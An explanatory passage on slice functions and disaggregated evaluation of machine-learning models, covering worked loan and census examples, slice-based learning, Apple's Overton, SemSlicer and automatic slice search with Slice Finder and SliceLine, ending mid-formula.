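# Slice functions: locating where a model fails and using the result to improve it

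## What a slice is and what an average hides

A slice function is a rule that selects some of the cases in a dataset so that engineers can measure a machine-learning model on those cases alone. The selected cases form a slice, such as photographs taken at night or questions that take more than one step to answer. Engineers slice a model's results because an overall score shows how often the model fails but not on which kinds of cases. Once they know which kinds, they can try to fix the problem, often by collecting more training data of those kinds. Statisticians tend to call this practice disaggregated evaluation, and database researchers call it model slicing. Using software to find the slices is usually called slice discovery.

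Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, a survey of the field, use a toy example small enough to check by hand. A model has to predict whether each of 16 loan applicants will repay. It gets 13 of them right, an accuracy of 81%. For the seven women its accuracy is 100%, for the nine men it is 67%, and for men aged 30 to 50 it is 50%. Here are the nine men, with 1 standing for "repays" and 0 for "does not repay":

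| Case | Age | Ethnicity | What happened | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 30 | Hispanic | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | under 30 | Black | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 to 50 | Hispanic | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 to 50 | European | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 to 50 | European | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | over 50 | European | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | over 50 | European | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 to 50 | Hispanic | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | over 50 | Black | 1 | 1 |

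The last two columns disagree in cases 4, 6 and 8, so the model is right about six of the nine men, or 67%. Four of the men are between 30 and 50 (cases 3, 4, 5 and 8), and the model is wrong about two of them, which gives the 50%. One woman repaid and six did not, and the model predicted all seven correctly. Four cases are too few to conclude much from, since small slices often look bad by chance.

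### The slice function

A slice function s(x, y, ŷ) takes one case, consisting of the input x (here the applicant's details), the correct output y and the model's output ŷ. It returns 1 if the case belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. The number of cases in the slice is its *support*.

Some researchers use a narrower definition. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Slice-based Learning*, let the function look only at x. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, let it look at x and y. The version with all three arguments covers both, and it allows some slices that neither of them does. All 16 applicants go into this table:

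| The slice depends on | s = 1 when | Support | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the input | the applicant is a man | 9 | 3 |
| the correct output | the applicant repaid (y = 1) | 4 | 2 |
| the model's output | the model predicted repayment (ŷ = 1) | 3 | 1 |
| both outputs | the applicant repaid and the model predicted otherwise (y = 1, ŷ = 0) | 2 | 2 |

The second row is easy to miss because Godfrey and colleagues group their applicants by sex, age and ethnicity, so none of their slices isolates the people who repaid. The model is wrong for half of those people and for only one in twelve of the others.

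The bottom row is one cell of a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts cases by each pairing of correct output and model output. For this model, the four cells hold 11 applicants correctly predicted not to repay, two correctly predicted to repay, two who repaid although the model predicted they wouldn't, and one who didn't repay although the model predicted they would. The error rate within a cell is 0% or 100% by definition, so it is more useful to count the cases and read them. Both applicants in the bottom row are European men, which at least suggests where to look next.

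Slices based on the model's output matter a good deal for language models. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates responses that hit their length limit before reaching an answer, responses that stop normally but contain no answer the scoring program can read, and responses that finish with a wrong answer. Accuracy counts all three as the same failure. But letting the model continue might fix a response that hit its limit, while a finished wrong answer needs checking or revising.

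### Tasks and losses

A slice selects cases, whereas a *task* is one kind of output that a system has to produce, scored on its own. The two are easy to confuse when a model has a single output, as the loan model does, but many products have several. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Apple's engineers used to build and monitor such products, and its running example is question answering. To answer a question about how tall the president of the United States is, the product has to find the names in the question, match them to database entries, work out that the user wants a height, work out which person the question is about (the question doesn't name them), and choose how to display the answer on a particular device. Each of those is a task with its own right answer. Questions in a slice such as "questions about nutrition" can involve all of these tasks, and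 the product could be good at finding names in them but bad at working out what the user wants to know. If an output is a continuous number, engineers can also divide its range into intervals, called task bins, and score each one as if it were a task.

Accuracy only counts whether each prediction is right or wrong, while a *loss* is a number that grows with how badly a prediction missed. For yes-or-no predictions the common choice is log loss, which is −ln(p) for each case, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 75% gives 0.29, and 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, gives 0.69. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) use log loss to evaluate a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The average loss over 30,000 people is 0.35, which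 they say might pass as acceptable. It is 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men. For the 400 people with doctorates it is 0.56, which is closer to the 0.69 from guessing than to the overall average.

### How an average breaks down

Suppose a set of slices covers every case and no case belongs to two of them. Slice k holds a share pₖ of the cases and has error rate eₖ. Then the overall error rate E is

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

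Multiplying a slice's share of the cases by its error rate gives its errors as a fraction of all cases, and adding up these fractions gives the overall error rate. For the loan model, men contribute 9/16 × 3/9 and women contribute 7/16 × 0, which comes to 3/16, or about 19%. Average loss can be calculated the same way. In the census example, two thirds of the people are men, with an average loss of 0.41, and one third are women, with an average loss of 0.22, so the overall average is ⅔ × 0.41 + ⅓ × 0.22, or about 0.35.

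If a slice holds 2% of the cases, and a model fails on every case in that slice and on nothing else, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0% = 2%. Out of 10,000 cases, it gets 200 wrong, all of the same kind. A second model that makes 200 errors scattered at random is also 98% accurate, so you can't tell them apart by accuracy alone, even though the first is useless to a whole group of users.

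If the average error rate is E, a slice that holds a share p of the cases can't have an error rate above E/p. A model with 98% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of a slice that holds 10% of the cases. This limit only helps with large slices, and small ones can matter a lot. Ré and colleagues describe a product feature that accounts for 0.1% of queries but appears in an advertisement. That feature could fail on every query while the product still had 99.9% accuracy.

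Fixing a small slice therefore barely changes the overall score. In the census example, reducing the loss for people with doctorates from 0.56 to 0.35 would lower the overall loss by less than 0.003.

Chen and colleagues built a small artificial dataset to show the effect, with two unusual pockets planted in otherwise simple data. A standard neural network scored 96.6 overall and 52.9 and 68.8 on the two pockets. (Those are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true positives it finds. F1 isn't a plain average over cases, so the identity above doesn't hold exactly for it.)

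Gaps can be far wider in deployed systems. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported on tests of face searches on the UK's police database. At one of the lower accuracy settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. If 90% of the subjects in a batch of searches were white, 5% Asian and 5% black, the overall rate would be about 0.5%, less than a tenth of the rate for black subjects.

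The shares in the identity matter as much as the error rates, so an overall score depends partly on who or what is in the test. If the test had three men for every woman, the loan model's accuracy would drop from 81% to 75% with no change to the model. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined this effect on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote. Their data held about 135,000 votes on 53 models from the spring and summer of 2025, and roughly 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for anyone choosing a model for data analysis or mathematics. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, and minimax-m1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics.

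### Comparing a slice with the rest

In this report, *lift* is the error rate inside a slice minus the error rate outside it. (Data miners use the same word for a ratio.) *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured lift on 160 questions put to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question asked for a code that the model could find by following links between tables in a document. The model got 102 right, an overall error rate of 36%. It was wrong on 65% of the half that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5% of the half that needed only one. The lift of the three-lookup slice is therefore 57.5 percentage points, a difference that the overall error rate hides.

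Other papers, including *GH-ESD* (2025) and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), compare the slice with the whole dataset. That always gives a smaller gap, because the slice is part of the average it is compared with. If the slice makes up a share p of the dataset, the gap is (1 − p) times the lift. For the three-lookup questions, the gap is about 29 points, half the lift. A large weak slice therefore shows a smaller gap than a small one with the same lift.

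A slice's support, the number of examples in it, limits how precisely we can measure a model's accuracy on it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, repeatedly sampled a tenth of the 9,324 questions in a set of benchmarks, which left about 27 questions for each of 34 task types. The accuracy they calculated for a task type from those questions was typically off by about 8 percentage points.

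### Overlap, and why there are so many slices

The identity for E requires slices that don't overlap, but most useful slices do overlap. Case 4, a European man between 30 and 50, belongs to the slices of men, Europeans and people aged 30 to 50, and to every combination of those. Godfrey and colleagues list the 11 slices in their example that have a support of at least four. Their supports add up to 72, although there are only 16 applicants, and the model's three mistakes are counted 16 times across these slices. This overlap makes it hard to single out one weak slice. For example, men aged 30 to 50 and European men both come out at 50%, but each slice has four members and two of them are in both.

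Combinations of attributes still need to be checked. Suppose there are equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women, and a model is wrong about 20% of the young men, 20% of the older women and nobody else. Its error rate is 10% for men, women, young people and older people alike, so the difference appears only in slices that combine age and gender. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting on groups that cross the two or three attributes most relevant to a decision, where the sample is large enough, because aggregate checks miss these groups.

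The number of possible slices grows quickly with the number of attributes. A slice either fixes each attribute at one value or leaves it open. The loan example has two sexes, three age bands and three ethnicities, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possible slices for 16 people. With 14 attributes of ten values each, there would be 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion. Real tables are about this size. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searched census data with 14 attributes, which it turned into 162 yes-or-no columns. Nearly all such slices are empty or tiny, so a search needs a rule for which ones to ignore.

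Godfrey and colleagues fit the various methods into one template, which they borrow from SQL, the standard language for database queries. In slightly plainer words it reads:

```
SELECT    the attributes, the average of some metric
FROM      the test set (or the training set)
GROUP BY  every combination of the attributes
HAVING    some condition
ORDER BY  some ranking
```

For the loan example, the attributes are sex, age and ethnicity, the metric is accuracy, the condition is a support of at least four, and the ranking puts the lowest accuracy first. Changing any of these changes which slices look weak. Godfrey and colleagues also try a different metric on the same applicants, the extra income a rejected applicant would need for the model to approve the loan. Although the model's accuracy is perfect for women, rejected women would need an average of 45.2 more, in the units of the income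 column, compared with 24.9 for rejected men.

### Who draws the slices

The template leaves open where the attributes come from, and there are four main answers. Chen and colleagues leave it to engineers. For example, a developer whose self-driving car misses cyclists at night writes one rule that detects darkness from pixel brightness and another that calls an existing bicycle detector. Chung and colleagues have a program search the recorded attributes, since engineers rarely know every weak group in advance. Eyuboglu and colleagues address cases where nobody recorded the attribute that matters, by clustering a neural network's numerical representations of the images. Models that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays, for instance, can come to rely on the chest drain used to treat the condition, and the records may not show whether a patient has one. For language models, Zeng, Wang and colleagues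 (2025), in *EvalTree*, have a language model name the skill that each test question needs, then group the questions by skill. They found that GPT-4o mini, on a benchmark of mathematics problems, was right 75.1% of the time when counting combinations and arrangements and 49.1% of the time when using trigonometry to analyse shapes. Supporters of all four approaches face the same disputes over where to divide an output that has no natural boundaries, and whether a weak slice is real and means what its name suggests. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out that a model can do badly on the cases a search turns up and still do fine on the full set of cases of that kind. Supporters also disagree about whether training data aimed at weak slices does more good than the same amount of ordinary data, and about how often the data is what needs fixing.

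## The case for slices written by the people who know the product

A test set doesn't record how serious each mistake is. If a self-driving car's vision system overlooks a cyclist, that counts as one error, the same as overlooking a bench. The people who build the product know which mistakes are more serious. They usually also know a good deal about where it goes wrong, because they read its logs and hear from its users. Supporters of hand-written slices want to use that knowledge. They hold that engineers know which rare cases matter, and that a rough rule in code is enough to identify them.

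### Rules in code

For the developer whose car misses cyclists at night, the two slice functions that Chen and colleagues propose would look something like this in Python:

```python
def SF_night(image):
    return average_brightness(image) < 0.2

def SF_bicycle(image):
    outputs = noisy_detector(image)
    return "bicycle" in outputs
```

Chen and colleagues wrote the bicycle function. The night function puts their description into code, with a made-up cut-off. The detector is an off-the-shelf program that lists every object it rates as more than 50% likely to be in the image, so it will miss some bicycles and report others that aren't there. The brightness rule will count a tunnel at noon as night. Chen and colleagues accept such mistakes because engineers often have a clear idea of a slice that is very hard to define exactly, such as images with "a yellow light at dusk".

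Their rules for text are cruder still. One of them, for a grammar task, matches the letters "or" anywhere in a sentence, so it selects sentences containing "for" or "story" as well as those with the conjunction. Another is meant to catch words like "never" and "nobody", but the printed version compares whole words with single letters and would never select anything. They must have run a different version, since they report results for that slice. Rules like these take a minute to write, but someone should still check what they select.

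### Training a model on rough rules

Engineers could use such rules just to measure a model. Chen and colleagues also use them to train it, with a method they call *slice-based learning*. It gives a neural network a little extra capacity for each slice and trains the network to recognise when to use it. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cyclist in a video frame, it works like this:

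1. Each rule runs on every training case and returns 1 or 0. These outputs serve as rough labels for which slices the case belongs to. There is also a "base slice" that contains every case.
2. An ordinary network, called the backbone, turns the case into a list of numbers.
3. For each slice, a small *membership head* turns that list into a score q. A high score means that the case probably belongs to the slice.
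4. For each slice, a *slice expert* turns the backbone's list into a new list of its own. The expert is a single layer, much smaller than another copy of the network.
5. One prediction head, which all the experts share, turns each expert's list into a score p for the original question. A positive p means yes and a negative p means no, and the further p is from zero, the more confident the answer. Because the experts share this head, each can fit its own slice better only by changing its list.
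6. The network averages the experts' lists, giving more weight to some than to others, and a final head answers the question from that average.

The weights in the last step are softmax(Q + |P|), where Q holds the membership scores and P the experts' answer scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that the case is a frame filmed at night, and that the engineer has written one rule for night and one for buses. With invented scores, the weights come out as follows:

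| Slice | Membership score | Answer score | Membership score plus size of answer score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 2 | 3 | 5 | 92% |
| bus | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.1% |
| base | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |

The night expert gets most of the weight because the frame looks like a night frame and because the expert's prediction has high confidence. If the weights depended on membership alone, the night and base experts would get about half each. On an artificial dataset with four slices, Chen and colleagues measured an overall F1 score of 77.1 with equal weights, 78.1 with membership alone, 79.3 with confidence alone and 82.7 with both. But on the fourth slice, the score was 66.7 with both and 78.6 with either one alone.

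Training minimises the sum of three log losses. Write λᵢ for the output of rule i, y for the correct answer and ŷ for the final answer:

total loss = Σ loss(qᵢ, λᵢ) + Σ λᵢ × loss(pᵢ, y) + loss(ŷ, y)

The first term trains the membership heads to reproduce the rules. The second is multiplied by λᵢ, which cancels every case outside slice i, so each expert trains only on its own slice. The third trains the whole network to answer the original question.

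The rules appear only in the first two terms, which are used only during training. Once the model is in use, the membership heads determine which slices a new case resembles. This helps when a rule is slow, like a second object detector that would otherwise have to run in a moving car, or depends on private data that the finished product can't access. The heads can also correct some of a rule's mistakes. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 40% of a rule's outputs on artificial data, the membership head gave the corrupted points low scores. At 80%, it scored all points about the same, which effectively removed the rule's influence.

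### What it gained

The main artificial test is the one with two unusual pockets of data on which an ordinary network does badly. Chen and colleagues compared slice-based learning with two alternatives. One gives each slice its own prediction head but doesn't weight the results. The other, a *mixture of experts*, trains a whole separate network for each slice and another network to combine them. The F1 scores were:

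| Model | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
| Separate heads | 96.7 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |

Slice-based learning came close to the mixture of experts with about half as many parameters, and the saving would grow with the number of slices. But the slices were probably tiny. Every score in the third column is a multiple of 1/34 and every score in the last is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests the slices held 34 and 16 test cases. If so, the mixture of experts and slice-based learning differ by one case on each slice. The improvement over the ordinary network would be 13 cases on the first slice, which is convincing, but only two on the second, too few to be convincing.

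They also tried three real tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting cyclists in video. The grammar scores are correlations between predictions and correct answers, multiplied by 100, and the others are F1 scores.

| Task | Overall, ordinary network | Overall, slice-based learning | Average gain per slice | Largest gain on a slice |
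|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 57.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| Does it follow? | 67.0 | 69.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Cyclists | 39.4 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 19.0 on slices and 4.6 overall, but 4.6 is the average gain per slice on the second task, where the overall gain was 2.5. The overall gains on the other two tasks are smaller than the ordinary network's variation from one training run to the next (1.3 points for grammar and 5.4 for cyclists). The 19.0 is the best result out of 11 grammar slices, so some of it is probably luck. The modest average gains per slice are a better guide to what an engineer could expect.

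Two teams at Amazon tried the method again in 2021. *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger gain on the grammar task. F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on long sentences and from 0.65 to 0.72 on questions, while the overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.69. On a task with 64 possible answers, working out what a user wants from a short request, the average gain in F1 was 0.3 points. The weighting formula doesn't fit such tasks because it measures an expert's confidence by the size of a single score, and with 64 possible answers each expert produces 64 scores. The team therefore left confidence out and used membership alone. Versions that added a second set of weights, based on how closely a case resembles a typical member of each slice, gained between 0.3 and 2 points.

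The other team had live traffic from a commercial voice assistant. In *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the model has to pass each request to the right app, and the slices are 20 rare kinds of request, such as buying a book. Each slice function is a single line that checks the request's recorded type. Slice-based learning raised accuracy on the rare requests by about 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy means agreement with the existing system, so the model gets no credit for correcting that system's mistakes. *Upsampling*, which means showing the model rare cases more often during training, made the model worse on 12 of the 20 kinds of request, by 2.4 points on average and by 21 points on one of them. Slice-based learning made it worse on five, by an average of 0.2 points. The method's benefit was small, but it did little harm,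 which matters in a product that already works. The team worried most about how the model would grow, since every new slice needs its own membership head and expert.

### Overton

Apple's Overton made slices part of everyday engineering. By 2019, products built with it had answered billions of queries, and Ré and colleagues write that such products commonly have hundreds of important subsets.

Overton's example query, "how tall is the president of the united states?", involves five tasks and shows why an engineer needs to know about tasks as well as slices. If the product doesn't recognise that the user wants a height, it might give the president's age. If it gets the subject of the question wrong, it might look for the height of a country. The user sees a wrong answer either way. When each task has its own program and the programs run in a chain, it can be hard to find the one at fault.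 Overton instead trains one network to perform the tasks together. Engineers supply correct answers for each task separately, so they can check a single task on a single slice.

Engineers mark subsets with *tags*, which are labels on individual records. A tag might show when or how someone added the record's correct answer. Overton reports accuracy, or a confusion matrix, for each tag. An engineer can also declare a tag to be a slice, and Overton then adds capacity for it using the method Chen and colleagues describe. Ré and colleagues call a slice a "micro-task", meaning the same task on only the tagged records.

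An engineer using Overton improves an existing feature without writing neural-network code. The engineer reads the product's logs, picks out a slice where the model does badly, and looks at its training labels. Some may be missing, and others may contradict each other because Overton accepts labels from several sources, whose reliability it estimates. The engineer corrects labels, asks annotators for more, or writes a program that labels or generates examples. Overton then chooses the network's design and retrains the model, and the engineer checks the slice again.

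Ré and colleagues report that Overton reduced errors by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 compared with the systems it replaced, but their detailed results for four products include larger reductions, with factors of 1.7, 2.9, 3.6 and 5.6. A factor of 2.9 means 65% fewer errors. These results can't show how much of the improvement came from slices, because Overton also changed how the products got their labels and trained all their tasks together, and Ré and colleagues don't test these changes one at a time. The best evidence for slices is one product that gained over 50 points of F1 on a rare and complex kind of ambiguous query. The training data stayed the same, so new data can't explain the gain, but one success from a company with hundreds of slices is weak evidence about the typical slice.

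### From code to plain words

Snorkel, an open-source library, supports slice-based learning with one class for slice functions and another for a classifier that trains on them. Snorkel AI, the company behind it, now uses slices more narrowly. An earlier version of its documentation page *Using data slices* has a rule that selects questions containing words like "appeal" or "dispute", plus lists for adding or removing individual cases that the rule gets wrong. The later version describes using slices to track how well a language-model system performs. Both versions warn that slices can't be used directly for training. That restriction makes sense for teams that build on another company's language model, since they usually can't add membership heads to it, though they can still measure its performance on each slice.

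The weak point of using slices for measurement is the rules that define them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* surveys the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluations, and finds 17 kinds of slicing criteria. Nearly all of them use existing labels or something easy to compute, such as text length. Developers often want slices that are much harder to code, such as translations that are too literal. A keyword search can miss most examples of even a simple topic. Searching for the word "location" finds 6% of hotel reviews about location. After the researchers read 30% of the reviews in that slice and added phrases such as "close to" and "neighborhood", the search still found only 65%.

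SemSlicer makes a slice function out of a language model and a question. The user types a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into "Is the text related to Muslim?", which the user can reword. A strong model (GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 tests) answers the question for eight sample texts. SemSlicer puts those answers into a prompt as examples, and a smaller, cheaper model uses the prompt to answer yes or no for every text in the dataset.

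The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members they knew, from datasets of product reviews, hotel reviews, online comments and hate speech. The average F1 was 71.6 for the best fully automatic version and 75.9 when a person helped to write the question. Scores varied widely between slices. The automatic version scored 95 on hate-speech test cases about Muslims and 30 on online comments about men. The researchers also reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have selected wrongly, and judged that 24 did belong. The human annotators had missed these, such as comments that mention scripture but never use the word "Christian".

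Finding one slice among 6,000 online comments with SemSlicer cost between $0.26 and $1.70 without human help and up to $9.56 with it. The researchers estimate that crowdworkers would have charged $432. The best automatic version took about 15 minutes. At these prices, an engineer can afford to try a slice, read it and change the question. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained words like "she". The researcher turned out to want texts about power imbalances between the sexes, and SemSlicer produced that slice and two related ones in seven minutes.

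Even a rough slice, with an F1 of 72, can expose a weak spot. Suppose that a share π of the selected cases belong to the slice and the rest are ordinary cases from outside it. The error rate among the selected cases is then π × (error rate inside) + (1 − π) × (error rate outside). The measured lift, meaning the increase over the error rate outside, is therefore π times the true lift. If half the selected cases don't belong, a lift of 20 points shows up as 10, which is still visible in a large enough slice. The lift shrank in this way for online comments about women, where SemSlicer's F1 was only 42.5. A model for detecting toxic comments was right on 93.5% of all comments, 87.3% of the true slice and 89.4% of SemSlicer's version. Across the 26 slices, a model did significantly worse than average on seven. SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm.

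The calculation assumes that the rule's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which can easily be false for keyword rules. A search for "Muslim" and "Islam" finds comments that name the subject, and a model might do much better or worse on those than on comments that refer to it only indirectly.

SemSlicer calls the language model once for every case, which becomes expensive with large datasets or hundreds of slices. Database researchers face the same problem when they let users filter a table with a question in plain words. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups similar texts, calls the model on a small sample from each group and applies the majority answer to the rest. If the answers for a sample are too evenly split, the method divides the group further or calls the model on every text in it. Picking out the positive reviews among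 50,000 film reviews took 404 calls. The method classified about 93% of the reviews correctly, compared with 95% when the model was called on each one.

This shortcut fails on rare slices. Hou and colleagues also looked for online profiles that link to social media, which made up 3.3% of about 9,400 profiles. Asking about each profile gave an F1 of 0.63, while the shortcut gave 0.06. Because matches were so rare, almost every sample came back as nearly all "no", and the method applied "no" to everyone else in the group. Its accuracy was still 96.7%, the same as answering "no" every time. A stricter setting raised F1 to 0.58 but required asking about roughly half the profiles individually. Hand-written slices are often worth having because they are rare, and for those an engineer should still expect to make one call per case.

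### Weaknesses that nobody foresees

Engineers can't write a rule for a weakness they haven't thought of. The evidence for hand-written slices doesn't really test whether engineers think of the right slices. For their two language tasks, Chen and colleagues took most of their slices from an error analysis published by other researchers, so the likely trouble spots were already known. The survey of ZenoHub suggests that developers left to themselves write the rules that are easy to write.

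The problem is worse for products built on language models, where a small change to a prompt can affect behaviour that nobody was thinking about. A single test case that used to pass and now fails tells a developer little, because a new version can be better overall and still lose some cases. The overall score doesn't show which behaviour has got worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore favours checking a new version slice by slice and rejecting it if its score on any slice falls below a threshold, such as the old version's score. But software finds the slices, by grouping similar test cases on which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed.

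Supporters of hand-written slices can reply that how a slice was found doesn't affect whether it matters. Cyclists at night would be just as important if a customer's complaint or an automatic search had drawn attention to them. A search can show that a model is wrong on 30% of some group, but not whether those errors are a nuisance or a danger. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* divides the work in a similar way. Automatic discovery, reading through errors and deliberately attacking the model all produce guesses about what is going wrong. An engineer then writes a slice function to test each guess on all the relevant cases, including the ones the model gets right.

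The slice function also remains useful afterwards, because it can select the same kind of case from next month's data. It is therefore worth having even for a slice on which the model does well, such as the queries in Apple's advertisement, because the engineers want to know at once if performance drops. Before a company launches a feature, there may be no failures to search. Ré and colleagues describe engineers who make up example queries for the new feature at this stage and declare them a slice.

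The reply is convincing about who should decide which slices matter, but it no longer supports the claim that engineers already know where their product is weak. They know some of the weaknesses, but a team that measures only the slices it thought of can score well on all of them and still be failing a group of users it has never considered.

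## The case for searching recorded attributes

A data table usually records far more about each case than an engineer will think to check. The census data that Chung and colleagues use lists each person's education, occupation, marital status and a dozen other attributes. A program can try every value of every attribute, then every pair of values, and report the groups on which the model does worst. Chung and colleagues, who built such a program called Slice Finder, argue that engineers miss weak slices even after exploring the data for a long time.

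Slice Finder also argues against the automatic alternative of clustering similar cases and scoring each cluster. The cases in a cluster may share no attribute value, so someone has to read them and guess what they have in common. A slice such as "people with doctorates" has a clear description, and an engineer can tell from it what kind of data to collect. Slice Finder therefore looks only for slices defined by a few conditions joined by "and". The slices must also be large enough to matter, and the model's poor performance on them must not be due to chance.

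### Slice Finder's two tests

Slice Finder compares each slice S with its counterpart S′, which is every case outside the slice. It checks whether the average loss is reliably higher inside, using a standard statistic called Welch's t:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S²/|S| + σ_S′²/|S′|)

Here μ is the average loss, σ² is the variance of the individual losses, and |S| is the support. A large t means that chance is an unlikely explanation. But with enough cases even a trivial gap produces a large t, so Slice Finder also measures the gap against how much losses vary from case to case:

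effect size = √2 × (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The user chooses the smallest effect size worth reporting.

These are some of the census slices. Chung and colleagues give all the figures except the loss outside each slice, which follows from the others.

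| Slice | People | Loss inside | Loss outside | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The loss is higher for people in professional occupations than for men, but the effect size is larger for men because their counterpart is women, for whom the model does very well.

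People with doctorates have the largest effect size, but the statistical evidence is stronger for men because there are many more of them. If losses vary equally inside and outside each slice, t is about 23 for men and 6.6 for people with doctorates. If only ten people had doctorates and their average loss were the same, t would be about 1, which often happens by chance.

### Searching the combinations

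Slice Finder lists the slices with the fewest conditions first. Among slices with the same number of conditions, larger ones come first, and effect size breaks any ties. It never reports a slice that only adds conditions to one that already qualifies, so if "doctorate" qualifies, it doesn't report "doctorate and male".

Chung and colleagues tried two ways of searching. One trains a decision tree, which splits the data in two using the question that best separates the model's mistakes from its successes, and then splits each part again. The parts never overlap, so the tree can't report two weak slices that share members. Once it has split on marital status, every slice below that split includes a condition on marital status. The other method, *lattice search*, first checks each attribute value on its own. It then takes the slices that didn't qualify, adds one condition to each, and checks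 again.

On the census data, both methods put married people first (14,065 people, effect size 0.58). The tree's next slice was seven unmarried people with less than a bachelor's degree and capital gains between $7,298 and $8,614. Lattice search's next slices were husbands, wives, people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 and people with a capital gain of exactly $4,386. These are easier to read, but husbands and wives total 13,869, so together they are probably almost the same people as the married slice. Slice Finder doesn't detect this overlap because "husband" and "married" are values of different attributes. Chung and colleagues left out the significance test when they made these lists, and the tree's slice of seven people, with a t of about 1.5, would probably fail it.

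The accuracy test used weak slices planted by randomly flipping the correct answers of half the cases in them. Lattice search found these slices most accurately, the tree came second and clustering was far behind. The test was bound to favour lattice search, though, because every planted slice was a combination of attribute values. A more neutral result is that clusters in the real data had effect sizes close to zero, so grouping similar cases didn't find weak spots.

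### Limiting false discoveries

Eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a search can easily run thousands. The standard corrections require knowing the number of tests in advance, which is impossible with Slice Finder because the user can ask for more slices at any time.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing*, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each significant result adds to it, so a search that keeps finding real weaknesses can continue. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries, divided by the expected number of all discoveries, below a chosen level. Slice Finder stakes its whole budget on each test. Chung and colleagues chose this because the search starts with large slices, where a real difference is easiest to detect. However, if an early test finds no significant difference,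 little of the budget is left for later tests.

### Ranges for numbers

A condition such as "age = 37" selects too few people to be useful, so Slice Finder first divides each numeric attribute into ranges, such as 20 to 29. It can choose ranges that each hold about the same number of cases. For an attribute with many categories, it keeps the most common ones and groups the rest as "other values".

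Cutting an attribute such as age into ranges can hide a weak slice. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of people aged 28 to 32 and 10% of everyone else, and there are equally many people of each age. The range 20 to 29 includes two of the weak years, so its error rate is only 16%. The range 30 to 39 includes three, so its error rate is only 19%.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids choosing ranges in advance. One version sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors (prediction minus correct value), after subtracting the average error from each. If the model underestimates the incomes of people under 30 and nobody else, the total falls until age 30 and then climbs back to zero. The lowest point shows where to split. If age makes no difference, the total divided by σ√n should stay within about 1.36 of zero in 95% of datasets, where σ is the standard deviation of the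 errors and n is the number of cases. A second running total, of squared errors, catches groups for which the predictions are erratic but not too high or too low on average. But the method builds a tree, so its slices can't overlap either.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm think that Slice Finder stops too early. If men qualify as a weak slice, it never looks at men with doctorates, for whom the model might be far worse. Their program, SliceLine, drops the rule against extra conditions and gives every slice a score:

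score = α × (e_S/e − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1)

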